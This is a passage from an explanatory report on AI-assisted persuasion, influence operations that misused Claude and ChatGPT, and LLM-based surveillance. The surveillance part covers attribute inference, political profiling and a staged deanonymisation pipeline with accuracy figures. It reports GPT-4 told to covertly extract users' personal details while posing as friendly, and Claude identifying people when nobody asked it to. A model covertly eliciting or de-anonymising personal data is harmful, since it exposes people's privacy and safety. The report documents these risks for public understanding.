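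False claims may not make a persuader much more convincing, but they also seem to do little harm to the persuader's credibility. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with volunteers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

A propagandist can therefore mislead people without making false statements. A chatbot arguing against a $15 minimum wage could cite only studies that found job losses, describe each one correctly, and leave out the rest. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but the reader would still get a misleading picture, and researchers running a persuasion experiment would count the conversation as a success. A large effect in such an experiment also does not by itself show that anyone came to believe something false, since some volunteers may have heard good arguments for the first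 time.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most of these results come from survey questions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, also measured behaviour. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. People who talked to the persuasive AI were more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

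Different versions of the AI were best at changing opinions and at collecting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate link is possible, but other results also suggest that the two effects work differently. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, at 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the approaches got the most, at 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

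An influence operation that gets sympathisers to sign, donate or turn up can succeed without changing anybody's beliefs, and an opinion survey would miss most of its effect. The actions in the study took little effort, though, and signing something takes much less commitment than voting.

### From a paid survey to ordinary life

The participants in these experiments were paid to engage with the material. In the contest with human persuaders, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A propagandist has to find people who will argue with a chatbot about a topic like tuition fees without being paid.

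Chen and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to try to draw people into conversations with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. A second advertisement offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. In the survey experiment, about 5 percentage points of the chatbot's effect remained after a month. If these 73 people responded in the same way, three or four of them changed their minds.

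The researchers used such figures to estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on how much of the video's survey effect would survive in the real world. The median estimate from 12 experts was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, while assuming the chatbot kept its full effect. At 14%, the video costs about $7 per voter, much less than the chatbot.

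People also say they dislike being approached this way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a planned campaign contact by a human or a chatbot. Respondents in both countries rated the chatbot worse on five of six measures, including acceptability and trust in the organisation behind it. The exception was willingness to take part, the measure most relevant to reach. However, a covert operation would not disclose that it was using a chatbot, and disclosure may matter little once a conversation is under way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a person or as an AI.

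Self-reported attitudes are also open to doubt, because someone who has just spent a quarter of an hour hearing one side may give the answer that seems expected. Later surveys reduce this problem, since politeness towards a researcher should not last for months, and they also show how quickly the effects fade. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The longest follow-up, by Hackenburg and colleagues in September 2026, reached 2,782 people from the contest with human persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

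Those months included whatever news, advertising and family arguments the volunteers encountered, so 1.9 points is probably the most realistic of these figures. However, the volunteers heard only one side of the argument in each conversation. In an election campaign, both sides could run chatbots, and some of their effects would cancel out.

### Reach against persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these experiments, argues in an essay that researchers have concentrated on the less important variable. His *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* starts from the fact that the total impact of a message is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each:

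I = N × e

Suppose a chatbot talks to 2,000 people and moves each of them 5 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The total effect is 2,000 × 0.05 = 100, equivalent to 100 people moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement. A dull post that reaches 1,000,000 people and moves each of them half a point has a total effect of 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000. To match that with the same audience, the chatbot would have to move each person 250 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

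Reach and persuasiveness count equally in the formula, but Tappin argues that reach varies far more in practice. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The experimental results are consistent with his claim about persuasiveness. AI had about 2.7 times the effect of ordinary survey workers and 1.6 times that of elite debaters. Those are large margins in a debate, but a campaign without AI could make up for them by reaching three times as many people.

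*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about AI and politics in general. They expect that most people will still see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They think AI will matter more by making production and monitoring easier for groups and governments that previously lacked the capacity. This forecast assumes that AI does not greatly change what people see.

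That assumption is open to challenge. A human canvasser can hold only a limited number of conversations, so the most persuasive format used to have the smallest reach. Software removes that limit. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to buy an advertisement to start those conversations. A company that built a slant into its own assistant, or an outsider who took control of one, would have both a large audience and a persuasive format. An ordinary influence operation still has to find its audience.

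Reach also matters less when a few people make the decision, as when someone writes to state legislators, or when a few thousand votes could decide a close election. For most mass propaganda, though, Tappin's argument is convincing. It also suggests that the number of real people who saw a campaign is a better first measure of its importance than the quality of its text.

### The liar's dividend

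Fake material can affect people's beliefs even when it fools nobody. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The advantage of dismissing real evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories about them misinformation. They proposed two ways the lie could work. It might create uncertainty, so that voters who cannot tell what is true give the politician the benefit of the doubt, or it might rally supporters, who take the story as an attack by the other side.

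Williamson reports in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* that politicians who falsely called a true scandal fake kept more support, among voters of different parties, than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic was less successful when the evidence was on video. In another experiment, fact-checking removed the benefit.

The weaker result for video may not last. The study first appeared in February 2024, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video. Such videos are now cheap and easy to make, so if voters trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, they have less reason to trust it now.

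Dismissing damaging footage as AI-generated can fail to convince people. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan, using the replies to a tweet in which a public figure named Ardol made this claim. Most commenters did not believe him, though people who reply to a tweet are not a representative sample of the public. One told Ardol that he was not important enough for anyone to fake. Many thought the inside jokes and local slang in the recording were beyond what AI could produce at the time, but that reasoning becomes less reliable as models improve.

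## What have real influence campaigns done with these models?

In September 2023 a Russian propaganda site called DCWeekly stopped copying articles from other outlets and started using a language model to rewrite them. Researchers collected almost everything the site published before and after the change. The switch is the best natural experiment available, because most other evidence comes from campaigns that AI companies caught, with no earlier period for comparison.

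### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet and credited its articles to journalists who did not exist. The operation behind it published more than a dozen invented stories there, largely about Ukrainian corruption, so that they would look respectable and other people would repeat them. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social-media users repeated one story, which claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles seem to have been padding that made it look like a working newsroom.

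*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. Before 20 September, every article could be traced to another site, usually the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit or the Russian state broadcaster RT, and little had been changed except the outlet's name. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere on the same day. A few articles also contained model output meant for the operators, including a note that the text took a cynical tone towards NATO. Evidently nobody was reading every draft before publication, and skipping that review is the cheapest option in Musser's cost formula.

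The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it switched to AI. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the switch out of this comparison, because the site had slowed down then and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. Software described each article as a mixture of 28 topics, with pᵢ the share of topic *i*, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the mixture:

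H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which means that articles mixed more topics on average. This average is a poor measure of a site's range, because a site that published one article on each of 28 topics would score 0.

A second test gives better evidence that the content changed. The researchers gave a language model each article and asked how confidently it could conclude that "the text mentions guns". The average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers accounted for articles about Ukraine and Israel. Coverage of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October might otherwise have explained them.

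The change in sources suggests a reason. DCWeekly had been copying articles that were already slanted the way it wanted. With a model to add the slant, it could also use Fox News stories and translated Russian state media. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to publish. The model gave a score of 75 to a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax agency.

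DCWeekly was also the Russian-backed site in the survey that found no loss of persuasiveness after a switch to AI. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Professional partisan writers wrote the older articles, which made the comparison a demanding one, but twenty articles on one war is a small sample.

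The comparison mostly concerns DCWeekly's filler articles. AI let the site publish more of them without making them less convincing, but the study does not show that AI helped the yacht story reach Congress.

### Measuring how far a campaign spreads

Investigators can learn little about a campaign's audience by counting its articles, so they often use the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It places an operation in one of six categories according to whether its content has spread beyond the accounts and communities where it started.

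| Category | How far the content has spread | A case with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of Kenyan political posts |
| Two | Several platforms without reaching new communities, or several communities on one platform | A French agency's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Campaigns by Iranian state institutions |
| Four | Beyond social media, into established news outlets | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic |
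| Five | Amplified by celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | Provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the cases described here |

A campaign's scale does not measure how persuasive it is. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known operation from before language models, employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. Its content reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but researchers still argue about whether it had much effect, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

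### Which campaigns found an audience?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. The company rated one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, a group of people producing material for Russian state media.

The Category One case came from Kenya. One person had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them sound like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The person also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found that the political posts did not spread beyond a set of fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform.

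The French case was far larger and did only slightly better. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different readers. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Paying a writer $10 an hour to spend an hour on each would have cost about $89,000, so the model probably saved a useful amount of money. Most of the articles got almost no response from real people.

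Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience, which may be part of the explanation. But the sites were publishing near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda by 11 September 2025, and the report covers operations Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. The network therefore had at least eleven weeks to find readers.

The Category Four operation did not have to build a following because it had a radio station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic in 2017. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to turn talking points into pro-Russian and anti-French scripts and posts. The station broadcast this material daily on 98.9 FM, and local news outlets and Telegram channels carried it too. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the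 country's president and to Russia, then score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

Russian state media had the same advantage. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to prepare articles for that outlet and for the news agency RIA Novosti, while other outlets repeated the stories so that they seemed independently confirmed. An employee of another Russian state outlet used it for captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which aired. But not every item reached a large audience. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

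Nimmo had described this problem when OpenAI published an early set of cases in May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) quotes him saying that operators without a credible way to get their content to people are "going to struggle". AI had helped the operators in these cases produce more text and better translations, but it had not helped them reach an audience.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

Influence campaigns can also reach an audience by placing material in newspapers they don't run. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that did this, one from Russia and one from Iran.

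OpenAI named the Russian campaign Dark Clark after Mia Clark, a false identity its operators used. As Clark, they set up a Social Research Center that supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America, and hired salaried researchers in Latin America. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and most of what they published seems to have been their own honest work. The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit material, and to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the operators' false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

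In one scheme, operators posing as education officials in Lima emailed Peruvian schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs. Articles accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI confirmed that the articles existed, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

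OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five even though the operators exaggerated their successes. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had reported disrupting. The operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some of them they claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian campaign, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, created seven fake journalists who pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of their articles. The outlets were mostly small and medium-sized, although one had almost two million Facebook followers. ChatGPT polished the articles and drafted the pitches to editors. It also wrote batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The same people used the same tools for both, but they did much better when an editor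 gave them access to an existing readership.

OpenAI had seen the same split in an earlier Chinese operation, which placed long articles criticising the United States in Latin American newspapers, perhaps by paying for the space. The company rated it in Category Four, but the operation's social-media posts about a Chinese dissident got minimal engagement.

Looking respectable is not enough by itself to attract a large audience. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that people in Russia were promoting with ChatGPT. Much of the research on its website appears to be copied and misattributed. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its own current and former experts on the institute's roster, none of whom had heard of it. The institute's audience was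 fairly small. Dark Clark's operators put in much more human work, including hiring staff and corresponding with schools, and got stories into real newspapers.

OpenAI said its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". That seems right for Dark Clark in particular. AI made parts of the work easier, but the campaign deceived schools, editors and employees with methods that propagandists used long before chatbots.

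### Where the ratings mislead

A Breakout rating can overstate the reach of an operation that posts in many places. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi campaign in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. One person had automated the production of fake news for rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. In each batch, the program requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. Yet Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, so Category Two seems a better fit.

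Investigators also have to rely on evidence that the operators can fake. An Istanbul company used Claude to build an election-manipulation service for Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each target would get. Someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. The company's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify them. OpenAI once rated Stop News, a Russian operation, in Category Three partly because of partnerships that were probably fictional (OpenAI, 2025).

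The scale can also make a dangerous operation look minor. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. The contacts apparently did not know the account was AI-assisted. The operation rated only Category Two, but audience size does not measure the risk to the people it profiled, some of whom were inside Iran, where contact with the opposition can lead to arrest.

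An operation aimed at a few decision-makers is also hard to judge by how far it spreads. Anthropic linked one Category Three campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, and used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, taking care that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. (Anthropic's summary of trends says that the testimony was delivered, but its case study says that the company could not confirm this.)

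### Elections, images and video

Several of these campaigns targeted elections, and the ones whose reach is known had small audiences. In 2024, OpenAI caught an Israeli operation whose targets included India's election. In August that year it banned Iranian accounts writing about the American presidential race, and *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reports no sign that they reached a meaningful audience. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the former Sputnik editor spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Her party won, but it is impossible to tell from the result how many votes the claims changed.

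These cases mostly involve text. The 2024 elections were the first large test of AI-made pictures, audio and video. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. In a December 2024 essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes and concluded that half were not meant to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, openly used AI to translate a candidate's speech or make an avatar.

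Neither figure is a good guide to how much AI content people saw. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, may count a viral image the same as an obscure one, and can miss convincing fakes. Both figures also predate cheap realistic video and the image models whose output Americans identify as AI-generated with close to chance accuracy.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a faked news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denounced it and won easily.

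For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, along with people working against propaganda there and in Taiwan, including fact-checkers and officials. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. Interviewees in Taiwan worried more about attempts to make certain opinions look common than about individual fakes. Both groups described AI as useful for translating material and converting it to other formats. Interviews cannot establish how common each use is, and creators may be reluctant to admit to deception, but the study suggests that counting deepfakes misses much of what propagandists do with AI.

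### Growing danger or modest effect?

Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, examined nine ongoing campaigns, including Russian and Chinese ones, in *Cheap Tricks* (2025). It found that all nine were using more generative AI, but that much of the output was crude and real users seldom engaged with it. Anthropic likewise reports that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement.

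Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, made the case for alarm in a 2020 *Atlantic* essay called *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*. She has largely been proved right about supply. A single person in Bangladesh could automate a fake news service, and one advertising agency could fill 70 sites in 20 languages. So far, though, this extra supply has usually not found an audience.

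DiResta's later work with Josh Goldstein gives a reason not to rely on that. In 2024 they published a study of more than a hundred Facebook pages that posted AI-made images, mostly run by spammers and scammers looking for money or attention. Facebook's feed sometimes recommended the images to people who did not follow the pages, and one picture received 40 million views. People's reactions to the pictures were enough for the recommendation system to show them to more people, without help from a radio station or a friendly editor.

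The pictures were apolitical, and content designed to please everyone probably spreads more easily than political arguments. Still, a page could collect followers with harmless pictures and start posting propaganda later. This is the most plausible way for mass-produced content to reach a large audience, since AI lets an operator try thousands of images and keep the ones the platform promotes.

The range of tasks has also grown. Operators in Anthropic's cases used Claude to plan campaigns, manage staff, build software and keep lists of targets. Some stored their instructions in files that an AI agent reused over hundreds of sessions. The campaigns also vary in subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reported on two groups of accounts, probably from China, that joined American arguments over issues such as data centres and tariffs.

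This record better supports the view that AI has had a modest effect on mass persuasion, at least until 2026. The more worrying evidence concerns small groups that can now do the work of a large office, and operations that use AI to deceive a few carefully chosen people.

### What developers' reports cannot show

OpenAI and Anthropic can see conversations with their models that outside researchers can't, sometimes while a campaign is still being planned. But Anthropic can no longer observe the campaign directly once its content is published, and must rely on public posts, other companies and journalists. If Anthropic bans the accounts early, the campaign's low reach may be due more to the ban than to weak content.

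The cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic says that it publishes the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, while OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four covert influence operations in its February update. We can't use these counts to estimate how common such operations are. Selection for novelty probably makes the average campaign look more sophisticated than it is, but detection has the opposite effect because careful operators are harder to catch. The Iranian operators, for example, used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

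Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with outside tips. OpenAI alerted it to the Kenyan activity, and the Central African case came from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates Russian networks. The Central African case was the only one to reach Category Four, so an outside tip, not Anthropic's own detection, first revealed the widest-reaching operation it rated.

Each company also sees only what happens on its own models. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write descriptions of images, but presumably made the pictures with another company's software. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that an operation Anthropic had exposed belonged to an actor OpenAI had caught the year before. Lautman describes a clearer case, in which investigators in July 2026 found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence organisation, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.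 Anthropic tied the Central African operator to Politology, while OpenAI found possible links between Politology and Dark Clark but could not confirm them. Neither company would have seen any use of open-weight models.

These reports cannot show what the operators would have achieved without AI. Radio Lengo Songo had been broadcasting for years before a chatbot wrote its scripts, and fake journalists were placing articles long before ChatGPT was available to polish them. Measuring the difference AI made would require records from before and after a campaign adopted it, as well as data on who read the articles. The DCWeekly study had the records but not the readership data.

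## How do language models automate surveillance of what people write?

The AI agent in Anthropic's People's Mojahedin case read about 8,400 Telegram posts by one activist. A person would need 70 hours to read them at half a minute each. If the posts averaged 100 tokens, processing them with GPT-6 Luna would cost about eight cents.

Analysts' time used to limit how much of people's writing an organisation could monitor. A computer could copy a million messages, but somebody had to read them, so the organisation had to choose whose to read, and its shortage of staff protected everyone else. Keyword searches helped only a little, because a search for "protest" finds people protesting about parking fines and misses those who call their demonstration a walk.

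A language model can do most of a surveillance analyst's job. It can translate posts from languages the analysts don't speak, sort posts by topic or by the author's apparent loyalty, guess facts the author never stated, link accounts run by the same person, and draft a file on that person.

### Guessing facts that nobody stated

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) introduces attribute inference, which means guessing personal facts from text that does not state them. In the paper's example, a Reddit user complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that kind of turn.

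The researchers tested it on 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read every profile and recorded what they could infer about the person's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. After they dropped the answers they were unsure of, 1,066 remained. Nine language models then guessed the same attributes from the same comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). It scored 86.2% on location, although it had no list of places to choose from.

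Unlike GPT-4, the human readers could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from, but they took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes a profile. At that speed, one person would need about 120 working years to read a million profiles. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. It would therefore need about 900 hours to read a million profiles, or nine hours if a hundred copies ran at once.

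The 85.5% measures the model's agreement with a careful reader, which can differ from accuracy. If a teenager had posed as a 40-year-old surgeon and both the reader and the model had believed it, the test would have counted the model's answer as correct. The comments also came from forums where people tend to reveal personal details. Still, an organisation that plans to replace its human readers wants this kind of agreement.

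More recent tests report similar accuracy on other data. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reports 86.7% on SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic comments, and 84.6% on another collection, PANDORA. Its system was no more accurate than simpler ones, but it cited supporting posts for more than 98% of its guesses. Removing those posts reduced its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. An analyst could use the citations to check a guess, and a worried user could use them to decide which posts to delete. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that models were faster and more accurate than human profilers on more than 500 synthetic profiles, though language models also graded the guesses.

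A chatbot can draw personal information out of people in conversation, without waiting for them to post it. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to find out each user's location, age and sex. Over 224 conversations, it guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. The users were also copies of GPT-4, instructed not to reveal these facts, so the experiment shows that the method is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work on real people.

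### Sorting people by loyalty

A security bureau may care more about someone's political allegiance than their age. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they wrote about subjects other than politics, such as religion, health or music. They tested it on the writing of 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

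Their results use a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

averaged over the two parties, so that random guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. From a Reddit user's comments in a single non-political forum, GPT-4o scored 0.61. When the researchers combined its guesses across forums and kept only the ones it was most confident about, the score rose to 0.80. On Debate.org the same method reached 0.69. Religion gave people away more than sport or fashion did, and some of the telling words were names like Taylor Swift and Tesla, which have picked up political associations.

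The Reddit users were probably easy cases, because people who win approval in a partisan forum tend to be committed partisans. Models did less well on more ordinary people in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the usernames of 1,384 X users who had described themselves in a 2018 survey. The models looked up the accounts and guessed each person's age group, gender, social class and politics. Politics was the hardest to guess, and o3 got it right less than half the time.

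Every other score was above 50%. For age, though, answering "25 to 64" for everybody would probably also have been right more than half the time, because the median age in the survey was 33 and that range was one of the four age groups.

The models also gave answers when they had almost no information. In a smaller trial, X suspended many of the accounts the researchers had created, leaving only a name and a profile picture visible, but the models still guessed the owners' politics. An official who later finds the label "conservative" in a database can't tell whether a model based it on a thousand posts or only on a name and a picture.

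### Drafting the file

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system that writes a whole file on a person, modelled on how police profile unknown offenders. One agent plans the work, a second collects the person's posts in small batches, a third extracts personal details, and a fourth merges these into the file and resolves contradictions. Every entry records a fact, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and the evidence for it.

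Du and colleagues ran their system with GPT-4 on 250 pseudonymous Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 profile entries per person, some of them about health and relationships. One user's worry about fitting into a Mazda Miata hinted at his height. The researchers estimated that the system was more than 120 times as fast as human profilers and cost a fiftieth as much. Two of them checked 1,000 entries and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5. They could judge only whether an entry followed from the posts, because they had no way to ask the users if it was true.

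A file can reveal much more than any of the posts behind it. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, give the example of a delivery screenshot, a nearby restaurant and a station on the way home, which together may narrow down where somebody lives. They built a test with 50 invented users and 500 posts, and proposed a score for how badly a profile exposes someone:

exposure = Σ gⱼsⱼ / Σ sⱼ

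Here sⱼ is how sensitive fact *j* is for that person, from 1 to 5, and gⱼ is how precisely the system found it, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (exact). Suppose a person wants to hide a home address with sensitivity 5 and an occupation with sensitivity 2. If a system finds the exact occupation but only the city of the address, which might count as 0.4, it scores (0.4 × 5 + 1 × 2)/7 = 0.57. An ordinary accuracy measure would count both guesses as correct, for a score of 100%.

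A single agent scored 0.44 on this test. Peng and colleagues' system, which forms a hypothesis and then goes back through the posts for evidence, scored 0.55. It improved most on facts that no single post revealed.

### From a pseudonym to a name

Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person, or to another account of the same person. It has long been possible. In 2006 AOL released search histories without names, and people identified some of the searchers. Researchers later did the same with film ratings published by Netflix. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) argues that anonymity mostly survived because deanonymisation took expertise and a lot of patience.

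In a repeat of the Netflix exercise, AI agents had to match a few ratings, with some errors added, to one of 1,000 anonymous users. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the purpose-built method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. In another test, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to a named person in 16 of 20 cases where the user had requested an ordinary analysis and had not asked it to identify anyone.

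In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) worked directly from forum posts, which lack the tabular structure of film ratings. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%, and mostly gave no name for the others.

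Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, identifying 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Sending an agent to search the web for every account is slow and makes it hard to tell how much the search engine contributed. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a four-stage method that looks for each person in a fixed pool of candidates.

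In the first stage, *extract*, a language model turns each person's posts into a short description of details such as their work, interests and location. In the second, *search*, software converts each description into a vector and finds the candidates whose vectors are closest, much as CLIP matches captions to pictures. This reduces tens of thousands of candidates to a hundred or fewer. In the third, *reason*, a language model compares the person with the shortlisted candidates and picks the best match or none. In the last, *calibrate*, the method gives each proposed link a confidence score and discards links that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong links but also loses some correct ones.

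They ran three tests. In the first, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's Hacker News accounts. In the other two, they split each Reddit user's posts in half to make two artificial accounts. One test separated posts in a general film forum from posts in smaller film forums, and the other separated old comments from new ones, with a gap of at least a year. For comparison, they adapted the method that had worked on the Netflix ratings. The table gives recall, the share of people whom each method linked correctly.

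| Test | Candidates | Older method, at 99% precision | Four stages, at 90% precision | Four stages, at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| General to smaller film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Old to new Reddit comments | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the LinkedIn test, most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage. Extracting and searching alone found 4.4% of people at 99% precision, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. (The paper also gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.)

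The film test was hard because the descriptions contained only opinions about films. At 90% precision, the method linked 3.1% of users who had discussed just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

Larger pools made the task harder, but only gradually. With *N* candidates, recall at 90% precision in the LinkedIn test followed

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

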